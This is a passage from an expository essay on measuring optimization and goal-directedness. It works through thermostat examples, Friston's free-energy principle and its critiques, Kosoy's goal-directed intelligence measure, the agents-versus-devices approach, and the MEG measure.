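The measure gives credit for any change in the probabilities, including changes that make outcomes less orderly. Suppose the 16-temperature room already has a fairly good thermostat. By default, 19 and 20 °C each have a probability of 7/16, and the other fourteen temperatures share the remaining 1/8 equally, which gives each of them 1/112. Now somebody installs a device that makes all 16 temperatures equally likely. Each of the fourteen uncomfortable temperatures becomes seven times as likely, and 19 and 20 °C each become seven times less likely. The divergence is

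(14/16) × log₂ 7 − (2/16) × log₂ 7 = 0.75 × log₂ 7 ≈ 2.1 bits.

A better thermostat, which always keeps the room at 19 or 20 °C with equal probability, scores log₂(8/7), or about 0.2 bits. The device that ruins the temperature control scores about eleven times as much.

The entropy definition would give the scrambling device a score of −2.1 bits. The two definitions agree when all 16 temperatures are equally likely by default, because the divergence then equals 4 bits minus the entropy of the final distribution, and scrambling scores zero. They can disagree under any other default distribution.

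Divergence is a reasonable measure of how much something influences an outcome, but it doesn't show whether that thing is optimizing. The scrambling device's larger score can be defended because the device has changed the room a great deal, and a saboteur might have installed it for that purpose. A brick thrown through a window also changes what happens in a room, though we wouldn't normally say that the brick is optimizing for anything.

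### Where does the default come from?

A good default distribution can also correct some odd results. A commenter on Wentworth's earlier post imagined a wall with ten rows of ten holes and ten heavy rocks, at most one to a hole. One person wants the rocks to fill the bottom row and another wants them to fill the top row. Each wants one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, which is 44 bits of optimization if all arrangements are equally likely. Filling the top row takes much more work, however. Wentworth replied that energy is scarce and has other uses, so the description should include it. Another remedy is a default distribution in which rocks tend to end up low, so that filling the top row scores more bits than filling the bottom row.

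With that remedy, the difficulty becomes choosing the default distribution. A commenter on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's first post argued that finding the right default is the whole problem. Getting a taco is much harder in a desert than in Berkeley. A default in which tacos rarely appear in deserts would give the right scores, but to construct it we must already know how hard it is to get a taco in each place, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

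This objection seems strong against a general theory but weaker in particular cases. For example, we can find out how often tacos appear in deserts without deciding whether anyone wants one. But reasonable choices of default can lead to opposite conclusions, as the earlier comparison of absent, frozen and randomized thermostats showed.

Other readers were unhappy that the score depends on somebody's beliefs. One feared that a programmer who knows where an algorithm will end up would have to say that it isn't optimizing. The reply was that the default describes a world without the optimizer, so knowing how the optimizer works need not affect it. Suppose we think an untidy room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without a robot. If the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits, even if we wrote the robot's program. We can also replace beliefs with an experiment by setting up the same untidy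 room twice, once with the robot and once without it.

The reply addresses the worry about the programmer, but certainty about the default creates another problem. If we know that the room would otherwise stay untidy, the robot that tidies it gets an infinite score. So does a robot that moves a single sock, if we describe the room in enough detail to include the sock's position.

### When frequent states become preferred states

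An analyst can avoid choosing either a goal or a default by comparing a system with its own long-run behaviour. The best-known theory of this kind is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which he and his collaborators apply to brains, bacteria and other things that persist. Its mathematics starts with a system that drifts according to fixed rules and is subject to small random disturbances. If the system settles down statistically, it has an unchanging steady-state distribution, which gives the share of time it spends in each state.

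The surprisal of a state is minus the logarithm of its probability in this distribution, so rare states have high surprisal. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes two main components in the drift of any such system. One circulates the system among states of equal surprisal. The other moves it towards states of lower surprisal, countering the random disturbances that would otherwise spread it out.

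Suppose, for example, that draughts disturb a room's temperature *x* at random, and a thermostat pulls it back towards 19.5 °C at a rate of *k*(*x* − 19.5). In the long run, the temperatures form a bell curve around 19.5 °C with a variance of Γ/*k*, where Γ is the strength of the disturbances. The surprisal rises with the square of the distance from 19.5 °C, and its slope is *k*(*x* − 19.5)/Γ. The thermostat's pull is Γ times this slope, so it moves the temperature towards lower surprisal.

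The room therefore behaves as if it were trying to avoid surprising temperatures. Friston and his collaborators go further and treat the steady-state distribution as what the system expects, and then as what it prefers. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) identifies the steady-state distribution over a system's boundary and surroundings with the system's generative model, its model of how its sensations arise. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes such a distribution as the agent's preferences. A system that moves towards its usual states then counts as gathering evidence for its own existence, which the literature calls self-evidencing.

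Wentworth builds a distribution from a utility function, while Friston starts with a distribution and takes its logarithm as the utility. If Γ equals *k*, the room is about seven times as likely to be near 19.5 °C as near 21.5 °C, so 19.5 °C has a utility about 2.9 bits higher. Wentworth guessed that Friston had probably said it all before, and a commenter confirmed that the two formulas match.

### Beliefs behind a boundary

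The more ambitious part of the theory is about what happens inside a system. Friston and his collaborators separate a system from its surroundings with a Markov blanket, which is a set of boundary states. Once we know these states, learning about the inside gives us no further information about the outside. For the thermostat, the blanket might be the sensor reading and the state of the heater. The inside of the circuit then supposedly encodes a belief about the room, in the form of a probability distribution.

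Free energy is the surprisal of the system's own states plus the KL divergence of its belief about outside states from their actual distribution, given the states of its boundary and interior. Divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than the surprisal. Friston claims that the internal states and the actions change as if they were reducing free energy. The system would then appear to infer what is outside it and to act to make its expectations come true.

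Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found several gaps in this argument. Friston's writings contain two definitions of a Markov blanket. In one, the inside and the outside do not influence each other directly. In the other, they are statistically independent in the long run once we know the state of the boundary. Biehl and colleagues constructed simple linear systems that satisfy each definition but not the other. They also gave a counterexample to the central lemma of Friston's 2013 paper, read literally, where the belief depends only on the internal states. If the belief may also depend on the boundary, the lemma is trivially true, because we can define the belief as the correct distribution.

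The 2013 argument also includes the inference that the belief matches the outside world because the divergence between them has zero slope. But a constant divergence has zero slope however large it is. Biehl and colleagues do not claim that the general idea is hopeless, and their objections do not apply to models that assume an agent minimizes free energy.

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied that some of these points are correct but none undermines the principle. They accept that the two definitions differ, and say the principle applies only where both hold, which early versions did not make explicit. They find the constant gap unremarkable and treat it as the difference between exact and approximate inference. The first reply is reasonable, although it narrows the theory. The second is weaker, because if nothing limits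 the gap, a system could count as inferring something about its surroundings however wrong it was.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined how narrowly the theory applies. They studied linear systems with weak connections between their parts, the simplest kind that could meet the theory's requirements. These systems met them only for a very narrow range of parameter values, in which perception and action mirror each other in a way that would be highly unusual in a living thing.

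Aguilera and colleagues also object that the argument equates the average of many changes with the change in an average. If the thermometers in many rooms all read 19 °C at one moment, with half the rooms warming and half cooling at the same rate, the average rate of change is zero, yet no room is staying at 19 °C. We need a particular room's history to predict what it will do, and averaging over all rooms with the same reading discards that history.

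Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how a system's most likely state changes. But they argue that Aguilera and colleagues misunderstood surprisal and free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum. They also credit the critique with improving understanding of what the free energy principle covers. Later work relies less on the steady state. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) treats it as an extra assumption that simplifies the mathematics, and applies the principle to whole paths through the state space.

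Another dispute is about who does the inferring. A scientist can use a statistical model to describe a thermostat without assuming that the thermostat has a model of anything. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguished inference with a model, which the scientist carries out, from inference within a model, which the system is said to carry out. *The empire strikes back* (Ramstead, 2021) critically examines this distinction from the viewpoint of instrumentalism, which treats scientific models as tools and not as literal descriptions. On an instrumentalist reading, saying that a room prefers 19.5 °C may just be a convenient way to predict its temperature.

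These criticisms mostly concern beliefs. Even if they are all correct, any system that settles down still has a long-run distribution, which an analyst can interpret as a preference.

### Can a system fail to get what it prefers?

Inferring a system's preferences from its long-run behavior removes some of the freedom that made the 2008 measure circular. An analyst can no longer pick an ordering to fit a single outcome, because anyone can estimate how often the system is in each state. A rock that tumbled down a slope once does not count as having optimized for the place where it landed. The inferred preferences can also be used to predict what will happen after a new disturbance.

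But treating a system's long-run distribution as its preference makes success automatic. If the system's present state determines the probabilities of its next state, as in Friston's equations, the divergence of its current distribution from its long-run distribution can never increase. This follows from the inequality that Wentworth used, with the long-run distribution as the reference, because that distribution stays the same from one step to the next. A cup of coffee therefore gets steadily closer to the room temperature it "prefers", and so does a ball in honey to the bottom of its valley. A thermostat with swapped wires would count as preferring a room at 12 or 27 °C.

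Friston and colleagues themselves call the free energy principle "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which describes how things move but cannot itself be refuted. They ask what things must do if they exist, rather than what they must do in order to exist. They also point out that the mathematics works for steady states of high entropy as well as low. A machine that shuffles cards forever, for example, has a high-entropy steady state in which every order is equally likely.

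As with Flint's tree, the analyst also has to choose a timescale, because a mouse's steady state over a thousand years is death. Friston and colleagues require only that the distribution stay the same over some particular timescale.

Friston's reading resolves the circularity only by defining a system's goal as whatever the system usually does, so it gives no evidence that the system was aiming at anything. It works well for systems that we already believe usually get what they want, such as a healthy animal keeping its body temperature near the right level, but badly for those that often fail. On this reading, a beginner who loses nine out of ten chess games prefers losing to winning by about 3.2 bits.

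We would normally say that the beginner wants to win but plays badly or misjudges the position. That requires letting the beginner's expectations differ from what actually happens. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) contrasts the free-energy principle, where researchers tend to look for a single privileged set of beliefs tied to a system's actual or typical environment, with an approach that considers every possible set of beliefs. Under the second approach, a system may believe its world is very different from the real one, so we need not treat its failures as preferences.

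Researchers who use the free-energy principle to build or simulate an agent usually specify its steady state in advance rather than waiting to see where it ends up. Friston, Da Costa and Parr explain that the modeller first writes down a generative model, whose prior probabilities then define the steady state. To simulate the chess beginner, a modeller could give winning a high prior probability, and the simulated player would try to win even while losing most of its games. The goal would then come from the modeller, as it does when Wentworth builds a code from a utility function.

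## Inferring the goal from behaviour

In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it chose its actions rationally, given certain beliefs and desires. For example, someone watching a beginner lose at chess can ask whether the moves are easier to predict if we assume the beginner wants to win. The physical stance instead relies on the laws of physics and on what the system is made of. On Dennett's view, we are justified in ascribing goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict what it does.

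Several researchers have turned this view into a calculation. They let an observer ascribe any goal, but subtract the number of bits needed to describe it from the score. A goal is therefore worth ascribing only if it explains more bits of behaviour than it takes to describe. The rock that scored 10 bits for lying in one of 1,024 places now scores zero, because the observer needs 10 bits to specify that place.

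### What a goal costs and what it explains

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed a measure of this kind. It applies to a system's policy, the rule that determines what the system does in each situation. If few random policies do as well by some goal as the system does, its success is probably not an accident. The net score of a goal is

score = −log₂ (share of random policies that do at least as well) − length of the goal's description in bits.

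The first term is the 2008 formula applied to policies instead of outcomes. The second is the goal's Kolmogorov complexity. Kosoy makes the probability of each goal proportional to 2<sup>score</sup>, so each extra bit of score doubles the goal's probability.

Suppose a simplified thermostat must either heat or cool at each of 16 whole-degree temperatures from 12 to 27 °C, which allows 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 possible policies. The thermostat heats from 12 to 19 °C and cools from 20 to 27 °C, so the room ends up alternating between 19 and 20 °C. We can score a policy by the number of temperatures at which it gives the right command. If the goal is comfort, a command is right if it brings the room closer to the range of 19 to 20 °C or keeps it there. If the goal is warmth, heating is always right. The description lengths for these two goals are invented.

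| Ascribed goal | Policies that do at least as well | Bits explained | Description | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 1 | 16 | 7 bits | 9 |
| Warmth | 39,203 | 0.7 | 4 bits | −3.3 |
| Exactly these 16 commands | 1 | 16 | 16 bits | 0 |

Comfort is therefore 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 times as probable as the goal that merely repeats the commands. The system doesn't have to be perfect. If the thermostat gives one wrong command, 17 policies do at least as well at providing comfort, and comfort still has a net score of 4.9 bits.

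The result depends on how we draw the random policies. If we choose every command by flipping a coin, a goal that only restates the behaviour can take fewer bits to describe than it explains. One reader pointed out that a person may make more choices than the number of bits needed to describe their brain, so the goal "act exactly as this brain would" would have this problem. The same can happen with the thermostat. If a program for its rule takes only 8 bits, the goal "do what this program does" takes about 8 bits to describe and explains 16.

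We can avoid this by making short programs more likely, so that an 8-bit program has a probability of 2<sup>−8</sup>. Repeating the program then explains no more than the 8 bits needed to write it down. But comfort also explains at most 8 bits, so its net score falls from 9 bits to at most 1. That seems reasonable for a thermostat, since "heat below 20 °C, otherwise cool" is hardly more complicated than "keep the room comfortable".

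In another version, Kosoy compares programs directly. A policy has at least *g* bits of goal-directed intelligence if, for some goal and some beliefs about the world, every program that does as well as the policy is at least *g* bits longer than the goal and beliefs together. A goal that only encodes the policy's own behaviour is about as long as the policy, so it gives a *g* of about zero.

Under this version, perfect chess would also score about zero. With unlimited time, a short program can find perfect moves by examining every possible continuation, and that program is hardly longer than the rules and the goal of winning. Kosoy therefore proposed counting computing time and memory as well as length. The penalty for time grows with its logarithm, so searching through all strings of *n* bits adds about as much as writing *n* bits into the program. A chess program can then get a high score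 because checkmate is easy to recognize but the moves that lead to it are hard to find.

Kosoy later noticed that the penalty for running time isn't strictly necessary. If an agent starts by considering every computable world, no program can calculate its best policy exactly, even by exhaustive search.

### An agent or a device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) explicitly compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device explanation, which takes the physical stance, specifies how the system responds to its inputs, while an agent explanation specifies what it is trying to achieve. For a falling stone, Newton's laws are more useful than saying that it wants to reach the ground, which would leave its parabolic path unexplained. For a neural network that plays Go well, the agent explanation is more useful because "it wants to win at Go" is short,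 whereas the device description is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers. Orseau et al. follow Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case, and a ball in honey would probably be one too.

The observer begins by considering an agent and a device equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)).

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over many possible agents or devices.

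Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices they considered respond only to the cell in front of them and their own last move. These inputs have 24 combinations, and a device can respond to each with any of four moves, so there are more than 100 trillion different devices. The agents try to reach one of the balloons as quickly as possible. Both devices and agents can make mistakes, and the calculation averages over possible error rates.

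The table shows how many bits it takes to describe a path under each explanation, converted from the natural logarithms in the paper. The explanation with the shorter description is preferred, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in its favour.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 |
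| Turning whenever there is a wall in front | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device. The slow path to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence for an agent, because it is longer and still hard to explain as a series of reactions.

For the path towards magenta and then green, the result depends heavily on which goals the observer allows. The figure of 43.7 bits applies if the agent can change its goal. If it must keep one goal throughout, the agent explanation of the same moves needs 132.9 bits, far more than the device explanation.

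Neither explanation fits the random moves well. Describing 100 choices among four equally likely moves takes 200 bits, so pure chance describes the path better than either explanation. But the calculation does not include chance as a separate option, so it gives a 92% probability that the object is a device. A high probability for "agent" could likewise mean only that the available devices explained the path poorly. For example, none of these devices has a map, whereas every agent knows the whole grid.

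Allowing every computable device would remove that handicap but cause another problem. One such device could contain a program that plans for any goal, so describing an agent as a device would never take more than a fixed number of extra bits. The agent explanation could then never be better by more than that number of bits, however long we watched. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing devices for computing time, but agents' planning would not be penalized, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting each bit of the goal's description twice. This might work, but they give no reason for choosing exactly two.

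### How well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare predictions based on a goal with random guessing, rather than with a device's predictions. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right.

A goal alone doesn't predict how competent the mouse will be, so for each average level of success the mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. From these policies, they choose the one that best predicts the mouse's actual moves and measure how much better it predicts them than a coin flip would. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is that it will do so with a probability of 0.8. This scores 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.28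 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit.

Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, though it does change the length of Wentworth's code. The score is zero for anything the system cannot affect. However, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit for wanting it, because that goal predicts its moves perfectly if we assume the mouse pursues it as badly as possible. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such scores a negative sign, but they leave this out for simplicity.

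They also prove a result that helps with Filan's liver example. If a system affects one variable only through an intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one, as long as we consider all utility functions over each. So if a liver affects someone's bank balance only through their health, it scores at least as high for health as for bank balance.

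When the utility function is unknown, the observer can try every function in a class and take the highest score. This is easy for the mouse, because only three utility functions over the cheese differ in a way that matters: the mouse can want the cheese, want to avoid it, or not care. The measure does not penalize complicated goals. MacDermott and colleagues avoid trivial goals by choosing target variables that exclude the system's own actions. Otherwise, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation would get the maximum score. For example, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little.

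Leaving out the actions may not be enough. If the target variables include the temperature before and after each step, we can tell from the change whether the thermostat was heating or cooling. A utility function could then reward exactly the changes that the thermostat's commands produce. An observer therefore also has to exclude anything that reveals the actions.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes it up an extra square 30% of the time. The agent gets +10 in the goal square, −10 at the cliff and −1 elsewhere. To model the unknown utility function, they trained a small neural network that assigns a utility to each square.

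In one experiment they made a good policy worse by adding random moves. The scores are in natural logarithms.

| Share of random moves | Score for the real reward | Score for the network's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero, as they should. But with 10% random moves, the network's utility function scores about eleven times as high as the reward the policy was designed to pursue. The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour can therefore differ from the goal built into it.

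A second experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and used the best policy each time. The score for the real reward was 37.8 with one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues say that it decreased as the task got easier, which is true overall, although it rose slightly between three squares and four. The score for the network's utility stayed between 32 and 36. They explain that the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the real reward does. This is sensible for a measure of prediction, but anyone using it to infer the agent's goal would get too narrow an answer.

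The score also depends on where the system goes. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the grid. The observer must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a recording of past behaviour isn't enough.

### An ordering without numbers

Altair thinks that agents need utility functions but that optimization does not. He defines optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering over time. Dovetail similarly defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering, and it treats an agent as a special kind of optimization process.

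Under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair explained the difference with five states, ranked from A at the bottom to E at the top. Suppose an agent can choose between these two gambles:

- a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D
- a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E

The ranking doesn't determine which gamble is better. If the five states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles are worth 2.4 on average. If E is only slightly better than D, the first gamble is better, and if E is far better, the second is. An agent needs numbers to make this choice, but gradient descent doesn't because it takes whichever direction leads downhill.

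*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that numbers are nearly always necessary. Most interesting environments are unpredictable in practice, so deciding which of two systems is the better optimizer requires comparing gambles. We could use optimization bits as the numbers. If the five states are equally likely by default, the first gamble averages about 1.0 bits and the second about 1.4. But this makes the attitude to risk depend on how common each state is by default, which has no obvious connection to the system's goal. The essay also notes that adding up such bits over time amounts to maximizing a reward, and suggests that a purely ordinal concept is then probably not much use.

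This is a good objection to using an ordering alone to compare optimizers. It is a weaker objection to Altair's definition, which concerns only whether a particular trajectory moves up the ordering. We still have to choose which times to compare. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the one before would exclude anything that accepts a temporary loss, such as a company that spends its savings on a factory. Altair replies that only the later state matters. If an agent values having had some experience, its memory of the experience is part of the later state and can affect that state's rank.

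In his *Draft* on an "optimization toolbox", Altair suggests using an ordering to locate an optimizer. His example is a glider gun, a pattern in the Game of Life that keeps producing gliders. We rank boards by how many gliders they contain, then flip one cell at a time, run the board for 1,000 steps and count the gliders. If flipping a cell greatly reduces their number, that cell is probably part of the optimizer. Altair expects most flips either to make no difference or to stop production almost completely, but he had not run the test when he wrote the draft.

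All of this starts with an ordering that somebody supplies. Altair says that inferring a system's target needs further theory. Kosoy's score could perhaps provide that theory in a deterministic world, because counting the policies that do at least as well as the system's own requires only a ranking.

### A button that destroys paintings

An observer can also infer the opposite of the real goal. For example, the discussion of *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* includes a woman who loves paintings but whose button destroys them, despite all the proofs that it creates them.

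Suppose she can press the button once a day and does so for 20 days. Of the 2<sup>20</sup> possible policies, only hers destroys that many paintings, so the goal of destroying paintings explains 20 bits. Every policy creates at least as many paintings as hers, so the goal of creating them explains 0 bits. If both goals are equally easy to describe, Kosoy's score makes destruction about a million times as probable as creation. More evidence makes the mistake worse, because each further day she presses the button doubles the odds in favour of destruction.

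MEG does no better. She pursues creation as badly as possible and destruction as well as possible, so MEG gives both goals its maximum score of 20 bits. Adding the negative sign would make MEG favour destruction.

The obvious remedy is to ascribe beliefs as well as goals. Kosoy's version with programs allows this because it evaluates a policy by the beliefs ascribed to the system, not by what really happens. Orseau and colleagues also let an agent have an imperfect model of its environment, although the agents in their experiments know the grid. However, the woman's 20 presses could then mean either that she loves paintings and believes the button creates them, or that she hates paintings and knows what the button does.

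The two combinations differ in how well the beliefs fit her evidence. Someone with ordinary starting assumptions who had seen all those proofs would believe that the button creates paintings. To believe the truth, she would need unusual starting assumptions, which take extra bits to describe. Counting those bits gives the right answer, but only if the observer knows what she has seen and which assumptions count as ordinary.

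Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo and a co-author who publishes as timorl have worked on attributing goals and beliefs together. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* does this for stochastic processes, systems whose behaviour involves chance. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), uses coinduction, a mathematical method for processes that never end, which describes what a process does next and how it continues from there. If an observer considers every possible combination of goals and beliefs, the candidates include both the right explanation of the woman's behaviour and the wrong one, so the observer still needs some way to choose between them.

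Showing her the shredded paintings could help reveal her goal. If she then stops pressing the button, a love of paintings would explain both the pressing and the stopping. Someone who hated paintings and knew what the button did would have no reason to stop. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that testing a system under changed conditions might distinguish its true goals from those that only happen to fit its behaviour. The test is less useful if she dismisses the shredded paintings as a trick, because we would have to work out why she doubts the evidence before interpreting what she does.

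### Which goals are easy to describe?

The 7-bit figure for comfort depends on using a language in which comfort is easy to express. In a language without a convenient way to refer to temperature, the same goal might take 20 bits. Its net score would then be −4 bits, and listing the 16 commands would be the better explanation.

Changing the language can change Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence only by a limited amount, as with Kolmogorov complexity. This may not matter much for a system that behaves well in a huge variety of situations, but it could easily decide the result for the thermostat. Watching the thermostat for longer would not help, because it only repeats itself after it has responded to all 16 temperatures.

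Kosoy also defines a perfectly goal-directed policy as one that no program can match. Whether a policy meets this definition doesn't depend on the language, but no real computer could carry out such a policy.

Even in a fixed language, different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A thermostat that keeps the room at 19 to 20 °C also keeps its sensor at that temperature. If the sensor is always as warm as the room, no observation can distinguish the two goals, so the choice depends on which is shorter to describe. A critic raised this general problem with Kosoy, who answered that it may be enough to produce behaviour that serves the goal, without identifying it. That works while both goals require the same actions, but they no longer do if someone holds a lit match near the sensor, because keeping the sensor at 20 °C then means cooling a room that was already comfortable.
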